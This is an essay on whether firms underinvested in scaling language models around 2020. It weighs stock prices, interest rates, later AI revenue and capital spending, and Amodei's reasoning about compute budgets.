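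When a reader asked Cotra's supporters for concrete examples of valuable models that companies would build before a transformative one, somebody suggested self-driving cars. Developers had spent far more on them than AlphaStar's training budget, and the cars still didn't work well enough. That seemed to show that companies had been looking hard for such models and that AlphaStar's level of compute wasn't enough for even a narrower task. The objection was that most of the money had gone on salaries, test driving and other costs rather than large neural networks. One participant guessed that the networks at Tesla and Waymo had less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3.

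The comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?* include a possible reason why carmakers were spending billions on AI without testing whether very large networks would work. A car has to carry the computer that runs its model, and the chips are expensive. In a private car they would sit idle almost all the time, whereas a data centre can keep them busy for many customers. Electricity was not the difficulty, since the power used by a car's air conditioner would let GPT-3 write about 700 pages an hour.

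Heavy spending on AI doesn't imply that anybody has tried every way of using the money, which weakens Cotra's adjustment. In 2019, Cotra's reasoning would have wrongly suggested that a $5 million training run couldn't produce few-shot learning, because somebody would already have done it. But Cotra's claim was about transformative models, and the reasoning is stronger for those because the payoff is much larger and more people would be looking for it.

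### Nvidia's shares

Someone who believed in scaling in 2020 couldn't invest in OpenAI, but they could buy shares in Nvidia, which made the chips that OpenAI used. The prices below are approximate and adjusted for later share splits.

| Date | Price of one share | Value of $1,000 invested on the day of Jones's post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 July 2020 | $10 | $1,000 |
| Late November 2021 | $33 | $3,200 |
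| Mid-October 2022 | $11 | $1,100 |
| End of 2025 | $187 | $17,900 |

Over the same period the S&P 500 roughly doubled. The comparison alone may not show that investors had overlooked scaling as executives had, or that anyone who read the GPT-3 paper carefully could have got rich.

One large gain can't show that a market missed a known opportunity, because an efficient price has to allow for unlikely outcomes. Suppose investors in July 2020 saw a 5% chance that Nvidia's shares would rise eighteenfold by the end of 2025 and a 95% chance that they would lose a fifth of their value. The average outcome is a gain of about 66%, or 10% a year, which is an ordinary return for a risky share. The price would have been fair even if the shares then rose eighteenfold. To show that it was wrong, a critic would have to show that 5% was an unreasonable estimate given the evidence at the time. The critic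 would also need a theory of how much return investors should expect for the risk, which is why Fama said that nobody can test market efficiency on its own.

Nvidia is also the company people remember because it won. Someone who believed in more computing in 2020 might instead have bought shares in Intel, then the biggest supplier of data-centre processors. Those shares were still worth less at the end of 2025 than on the day of Jones's post. A fair test would start from a list, written in 2020, of all the companies expected to gain from scaling.

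Nvidia's share price in 2020 is weak evidence of whether investors expected the projects Jones was forecasting, because those projects were small relative to Nvidia. At his prices, a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 needed about $500 million of chips. If five firms had each bought that many, Nvidia would have made perhaps $1.5 billion in gross profit, or 0.6% of its market value of about $250 billion. Even a trader who was certain that Jones was right would have expected only a small rise. The shares rose so much because firms went on to buy more chips every year, which Jones had not predicted.

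The fall in Nvidia's share price between 2021 and 2022 shows why even a correct investor may not push a price to the right level. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out in 1997 that most professionals who look for mispriced assets invest other people's money. When the price moves further in the wrong direction, the bargain gets better, but clients see losses and withdraw, so the fund has to sell when it would most like to buy. A fund that bought Nvidia in late November 2021 because it believed in scaling would have lost two-thirds of its money by the following October, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and would have needed very patient clients to keep its shares.

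A research manager inside a large company has a similar problem. Executives control the budget and judge the work by early results, so a manager who was right about larger models could have lost funding before training one large enough to prove it.

### What interest rates can show

Investors' expectations about AI ought to affect interest rates too, according to Chow and colleagues. Their argument starts from the Ramsey rule, a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation:

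*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate people expect, *σ* measures how much they dislike uneven spending over time, and *ρ* is how much they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have little reason to save, so either expectation makes lenders scarce and raises *r*. With *σ* = 1 and *ρ* = 1%, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and the 30% growth that some researchers expect from transformative AI gives 31%.

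At the end of 2022, the American 30-year real rate was 1.6%. When Chow and his co-authors put Cotra's later estimates of when transformative AI might arrive into a version of this formula, they got 5.9%, against 2.8% with no such AI. So investors weren't expecting it soon. If investors were wrong and rates eventually rose by three percentage points, Chow and his co-authors estimated that people who shorted American government bonds could gain about $1 trillion in total. They thought it unlikely that so many skilled traders would pass up that much profit.

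Their essay also warns against judging a bet by its result. Christiano had said publicly that he was shorting 30-year government bonds. The 30-year real rate rose by about two percentage points in 2022, which by their rule of thumb cuts the price of long-dated inflation-linked bonds by about 40%. Someone who shorted those bonds at the start of the year because of AI would have made a lot of money, but the authors thought the rise was due much more to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks than to AI.

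Several critics denied that savvy investors would make this trade. *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the bet ties up an investor's money until the investor is either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. On this view, someone who expects transformative AI soon should spend more now, but no individual can spend enough to move interest rates. The trade pays only if other investors change their minds some time before the AI arrives. Chow and his co-authors acknowledged this risk, but thought that only someone who expected AI to take over almost overnight could use it to explain low rates.

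In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explained why they used real interest rates rather than share prices. Real interest rates affect the value of every asset, because investors discount future profits at those rates. A dollar due in ten years is worth about 91 cents today at 1%, but only 56 cents at 6%. AI that made Alphabet far more profitable could therefore still lower its share price by raising interest rates. A reader replied that funds pay analysts to work out which of two shares is cheaper, but nobody pays them to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. On this view, share prices would be more efficient than interest rates.

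Another objection was that an accurate minority may not have enough money to correct prices. In 2020, after the result of the presidential election was fairly clear, some people made a lot of money by betting that Donald Trump would not overturn it. The evidence was public, yet the odds stayed wrong for weeks. Betting markets are tiny compared with the government bond market, but investors who took transformative AI seriously in 2023 also controlled only a small share of the money in bonds.

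More recent evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that bond investors are gradually coming to expect transformative AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simplest economic model, this means that investors expected slower growth, or thought that both extinction and extreme abundance had become less likely. Because there were few releases and much other news, the result is probably better read as no sign of a rise in yields than as evidence that AI progress made investors more pessimistic.

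Even if the bond market was perfectly efficient, interest rates in 2020 are weak evidence about whether AI training budgets were too low. Suppose language models were going to add $1 trillion a year to world output by 2030. A firm that kept a few per cent of that would have made an extremely profitable investment. But world output was about $85 trillion, so growth would have been only around 0.12 percentage points higher each year. By the Ramsey rule, real interest rates would have risen by about the same amount, a small fraction of their two-point rise in 2022. Low interest rates in 2020 suggest that investors didn't expect AI to transform the world economy soon, but they are compatible with a very profitable market for language models that almost nobody had noticed.

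## What later spending on AI shows about the decisions of 2020

By 2026 language models were earning a great deal of money. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to its prospectus for selling shares to the public (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). But a larger investment in 2020 could have made money even if a careful person at the time had no good reason to expect it to, so this revenue does not by itself show that the large firms were wrong.

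### A winning ticket can be a bad purchase

Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying $1 million. It is worth $1 on average, so buying it is a mistake, even for a buyer who wins and makes a large profit. Somebody who pays $2 for an even chance of $10 has made a good decision, even if they lose.

The results of very large language models are some evidence of who judged their prospects better in 2020, because the odds of success were unknown then, unlike the odds of a lottery. If one adviser had put the chance of success at 70% and another at 2%, a success would be 35 times as likely on the first adviser's view as on the second's. This comparison works only if the success is the one they were arguing about. Andy Jones was writing about projects of $1 billion or more, while the first ChatGPT ran on a descendant of GPT-3 that cost far less.

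People also tend to look back on the bets that succeeded. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 because it expected virtual reality to be the next big computing platform, and the division responsible lost more than $47 billion from 2022 to 2024. People rarely ask why Google didn't spend as much on headsets. A firm that funded every technology its own researchers were sure about would have funded both AI and virtual reality.

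### Budgets after GPT-3 and after ChatGPT

The timing of the spending is a better test of the two explanations. If budgets were low because people did not believe scaling would work, spending should have risen soon after GPT-3 showed that it did. If they were low because people doubted the returns, the large increase should have come only once customers were paying, which mostly means after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

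*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* recounts that by May 2022 several organisations had responded to GPT-3 by training their own versions, and Facebook was releasing one publicly. The biggest of these, Google's PaLM, came almost two years after GPT-3 and used only about eight times as much compute, whereas Jones had expected projects a hundred times larger within months.

OpenAI doesn't fit the revenue explanation as well. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, in a year when it earned about $30 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, 65 times as many as GPT-3, on hardware that cost about $800 million to buy. So the developer that believed most strongly in scaling took the risk of a much larger training run before it had many customers, using chips that Microsoft supplied and could reuse.

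The table compares revenue with capital spending (spending on buildings and equipment). OpenAI's figures up to 2025 come from its finance chief, Sarah Friar, and its 2026 figure comes from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Anthropic's figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), except the one for the third quarter of 2026, which comes from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the capital spending planned for 2026 and a comparison that implies the 2024 total. The earlier totals are rough sums from the companies' accounts.

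| Year | OpenAI, annualised revenue at year end | Anthropic, revenue for the year | Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Very little | Not yet founded | About $100 billion |
| 2022 | About $30 million (whole year) | Almost none | About $150 billion |
| 2023 | $2 billion | $41 million | About $150 billion |
| 2024 | $6 billion | $386 million | About $250 billion |
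| 2025 | Over $20 billion | $4.6 billion | About $410 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion (November) | $33.1 billion (nine months) | $720–740 billion (planned) |

The two revenue columns are not directly comparable. Annualised revenue is roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than what customers paid that year. The Decoder (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put revenue at $100 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024, well over twice what the prospectus shows. He was probably quoting annualised revenue at the end of each year. If the sales rate grew smoothly tenfold during each year, customers would have paid about 39% of those amounts, or $39 million and $390 million.

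Capital spending rose by half between 2020 and 2022, but much of the increase went on warehouses that Amazon built during the pandemic. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, the total hardly changed, because Amazon and Meta cut costs while Microsoft bought more chips. Spending jumped in 2024, which roughly fits the revenue explanation, since data centres take a year or two to build.

The size of the jump in spending fits the rational-doubt explanation less well. The four firms spent about $100 billion more in 2024 than in 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized sales of little more than $2 billion. Some of the new chips went into advertising and other cloud business, but most of the increase must have rested on a forecast. The firms had seen OpenAI's sales grow more than sixtyfold in a year and expected more growth.

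### Why the timing test is weak

ChatGPT may have convinced executives that the technology worked, as well as that it would sell, because those who had never tried GPT-3 could now type a question and see the answer. It also gave Google a serious competitor. Someone who attributes the low budgets of 2020 to disbelief can reasonably argue that the people who controlled the money came to believe in the technology only after ChatGPT, though GPT-3 had already convinced researchers.

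Conditions for spending changed over the same period. Nvidia's much faster H100 chip began shipping in late 2022. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* says that many researchers in 2022 had never had access to even its predecessor, the A100, and that the pandemic had distracted almost everyone from AI developments. Firms that wanted to spend more in 2021 might not have been able to get the chips.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) supports the overhang explanation, arguing that most of what the boom needed already existed before ChatGPT. Chip factories could switch between designs, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and most office work and a vast amount of text were already on computers. The article says the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022 and doubles every seven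 months. Doubling at that rate would have multiplied capacity only about 170 times by spring 2026, so either growth was much faster early on or one of the figures is wrong. Both rates suggest that chipmakers could expand quickly once somebody was willing to pay.

The test slightly favours doubt about returns. Suppose there was a 40% chance under disbelief alone, and a 10% chance under doubt about returns, that one of the large firms would train a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 between mid-2020 and ChatGPT. None did, which moves even odds to 1.5 to 1 in favour of doubt. However, DeepMind started on Gopher quickly with no prospect of sales, which is evidence for disbelief.

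### A billion-dollar language model in 2021

At the prices Jones used, $1 billion would have bought 100,000 V100 chips. Running them all for a year would have given about 280 times GPT-3's compute, more than four times the estimate for GPT-4. The engineering might well have failed, since the largest cluster Google used for the models of that period had 4,096 of its own custom chips, but if it had worked, the model would probably have astonished people.

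It would also have been a very wasteful model. Following OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, the firm would have trained about 11 trillion parameters on about 1.4 trillion tokens. In 2022, DeepMind trained more than 400 smaller models and found that large models need more text. The formula its researchers fitted to the results implies that a network of a few hundred billion parameters could reach the same loss with roughly a tenth of the compute. Training that network would have cost about $20 million by the summer of 2022, at the price per operation that OpenAI paid for GPT-4.

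These figures extrapolate a formula well beyond the models DeepMind tested, and the true saving could easily be half or twice as large. Still, a firm that waited eighteen months could probably have got the same result for a few per cent of the money. A firm about to spend $1 billion could also have avoided the worst of the waste without hindsight, because it could have afforded to run DeepMind's experiment first.

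Later revenue also rested on several things that did not exist at the start of 2021.

| What was missing | When it arrived | Why it mattered for sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training models to follow instructions, using people's ratings | January 2022 | Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter OpenAI model trained this way to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 |
| A free chat website | November 2022 | Anyone could use the model without writing software |
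| Nvidia's H100 chip | Late 2022 | It made large models faster and cheaper to run |
| Agents that write and test whole programs | 2025 | They became one of the industry's biggest sources of income |

A developer with a billion-dollar model might have found some of these sooner. OpenAI had been training models on human ratings since 2017, which costs little compared with the main training run. But raters preferred one model to another with more than a hundred times as many parameters, which shows how much of a chatbot's appeal came from something other than size.

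Suppose the firm had sold other companies' programmers access to the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and had taken in $300 million a year, ten times OpenAI's 2022 revenue, for two years before competitors caught up. If half of that revenue had gone on running the model, the firm would have had $300 million left to put toward the cost of the training run, and would have lost $700 million overall.

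Going by the annualised figures, OpenAI took in at least $0.5 billion in the first year after ChatGPT and about $3.6 billion in the second. If the firm had thought of the chat website a year early and its sales had followed the same path, it would have kept about $2 billion after spending half its revenue on running costs, and made a profit of $1 billion. On these two outcomes alone, the run would have been worth starting only if the firm gave the better one at least a 40% chance. Almost nobody at the time foresaw a hit like ChatGPT, including the people who built it.

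Even the better outcome is optimistic, because a model with 60 times GPT-3's parameters would have cost about 12 cents a page to run. If 100 million people had each asked for one free page a day, the firm would have spent $4.4 billion a year. It would have had to train a much smaller model to imitate the big one before it could launch a free website.

Company value may be a better measure of the return than sales. OpenAI's latest investors valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to the Hindustan Times report, so a $1 billion run would have paid for itself if it had raised a firm's chance of owning such a business by a tenth of a percentage point. This seems right, but OpenAI reached that valuation without a $1 billion run in 2021. It trained GPT-3 for a few million dollars and then GPT-4 for about $40 million, and added human ratings and a website. If the large firms missed an obviously good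 investment in 2020, it was probably a project of that size.

The developers who believed in scaling did not make quick profits. Anthropic lost about $12.3 billion on operations from 2023 to mid-2026, including $693 million in the first half of 2026, when it almost broke even. Nearly all of the $80.7 billion net loss in the headlines is an accounting charge, recorded because the company's rising value made its convertible notes worth more.

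### How a believer sets a budget

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI when it built GPT-3, and he has long been among the people most confident in scaling. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if he expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Fortune (2026) summarized his answer as a fear that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

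Amodei explained that a developer has to reserve data centres one or two years ahead, so it must guess its revenue that far ahead. Anthropic's sales had been growing tenfold a year and began 2026 at an annual rate of about $10 billion. If that growth continued, the rate would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that committed to $1 trillion a year of compute on that forecast would go bankrupt if its revenue came to only $800 billion. If sales grew fivefold a year instead, revenue would be $250 billion, a quarter of the company's compute bill.

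He was much surer of the technology than of the revenue. He put the chance of such AI arriving within ten years at 95% or more, and guessed it had about an even chance of arriving within one to three years. He didn't know how long customers would then take to pay trillions of dollars for it, but thought it might be one year, two, or at a stretch five. He also noted that returns to training grow only with the logarithm of the money spent, so once a company is spending $50 billion a year on training, another $20 billion may be better spent on serving customers.

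A person can believe in scaling almost completely and still hold back on spending because they are unsure when the revenue will come. Patel found this odd and remarked that he seemed to be convincing Amodei to believe in AI progress. Amodei also had an interest in making caution look wise, since Anthropic was spending less than some competitors and sold shares to the public later that year, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on his motives.

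The rest of 2026 showed the consequences of buying too little computing power and of buying too much. Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than tenfold, reaching $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Second Thoughts describes frequent outages that spring and botched attempts to save computing power that made Anthropic's programming tool worse. It suggests that OpenAI's aggressive earlier deals for data centres might now give it an advantage. By December, however, OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its own forecast, and it had committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. That averages almost four times its current annual revenue in each remaining year. Anthropic's fixed commitments of at least $265.6 billion through June 2030 average roughly its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace.

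Amodei's reasoning doesn't apply easily to Google in 2020. He was talking about sums that could destroy a company with no other business, whereas $1 billion was about 2% of what Google's parent company spent on research and equipment in a year. His reasoning applies better to OpenAI, which also believed in scaling and waited about two years before training a much larger model than GPT-3.

Amodei gave a simplified example in which a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $4 billion the next year, of which $1 billion pays for running it. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but the company still loses money because it is spending $10 billion on the next one. He expects competition to leave a handful of firms with healthy margins, as in Cournot's model. If his example is realistic, a $1 billion training run was a good investment by about 2025, when there were products to sell and customers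 who wanted them.

### A model in which the whole world underinvests

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of the world economy, puts optimal investment in AI far above even 2026's spending. In the simulation, investment in chips and research buys computing power, computing power automates more of the tasks that people do, and the extra output pays for more investment. A solver looks for the spending path that makes people best off over time. For 2025, it gave an optimal investment in AI of about $25 trillion, which Epoch AI compared with the $500 billion OpenAI and its partners had promised for their Stargate data centres. Because that $500 billion was spread over four years, the optimal figure is about 200 times the yearly amount. It is about 60 times what the four largest technology firms together spent on equipment in 2025.

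If GATE is right, Jones's complaint about 2020 was far too mild. But the $25 trillion is what a social planner would choose, an imaginary ruler who counts every benefit to everyone, while a firm considers its own returns. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, pointed out that it solves the planner's problem and is not meant to predict what a market would do. He suggested adding taxes, subsidies and other factors that separate private from social returns.

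Epoch AI's model includes two such reasons as optional features. One is that investors who aren't sure automation will arrive won't put up huge sums in advance. The other is that some of the benefit of research goes to competitors and the rest of the economy. Users can represent this with an "R&D wedge", which lowers investment in hardware research to match the smaller private return. A cautious executive in 2020 might have had essentially the same doubts about success and about how much of the benefit the company would capture.

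Another possible reason is that the model is wrong. Its default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, compared with the usual 3% or so, which the hosts of Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* found hard to believe. Epoch AI's researchers admit that no single model will capture every bottleneck, and they worry that adding bottlenecks until the result looks sensible would just mean choosing the result. They came to think the world might be underinvesting by more than they had supposed. That conclusion is fair for somebody who already accepts that enough compute will automate most work, but it doesn't show that firms in 2020 should have accepted this.

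### Whether firms now spend too much

Many investors have the opposite worry. The four firms spent over $210 billion on equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In that quarter Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Google's management also admitted that AI answers and its Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. So the threat to search income that reportedly worried Google's executives before ChatGPT was at least partly real.

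The stock market fell sharply that autumn. Daily Sabah's *'Huge repricing'* cites an AFP estimate that seven large technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in value in six weeks. Fakti's *Wall Street Journal* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares were down 48% from their peak, and cites forecasts of up to $7 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure by 2030, against at most $3.6 trillion of revenue from it. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months.

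Some of the fall had little to do with returns on AI, since investors were also reacting to local votes against data centres and upheaval in Nvidia's leadership. Customers don't seem to be leaving. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies, and none planned to cut their AI budget, though they answered between May and July, before the sell-off. Second Thoughts reported that rents for four-year-old H100 chips were rising, which would be strange if there were too many chips. The greater danger is probably that demand depends on a few buyers. In Mint's *AI stocks look cheap, but skeptics say it’s a mirage* (2026), a fund manager notes that the leading AI developers, including OpenAI, account for a significant share of long-term orders for computing capacity. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI will burn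 another $40 billion in 2027 even if its revenue triples.

If AI spending is too high now, it can't be used to show that budgets in 2020 were too low. The same executives may have copied each other's caution in 2020 and each other's excess six years later. A crash would strengthen the case that firms were right not to spend billions on language models before they had customers. It would do little to justify the decision not to spend $15 million, because OpenAI and Anthropic together already sell more than that every two hours.
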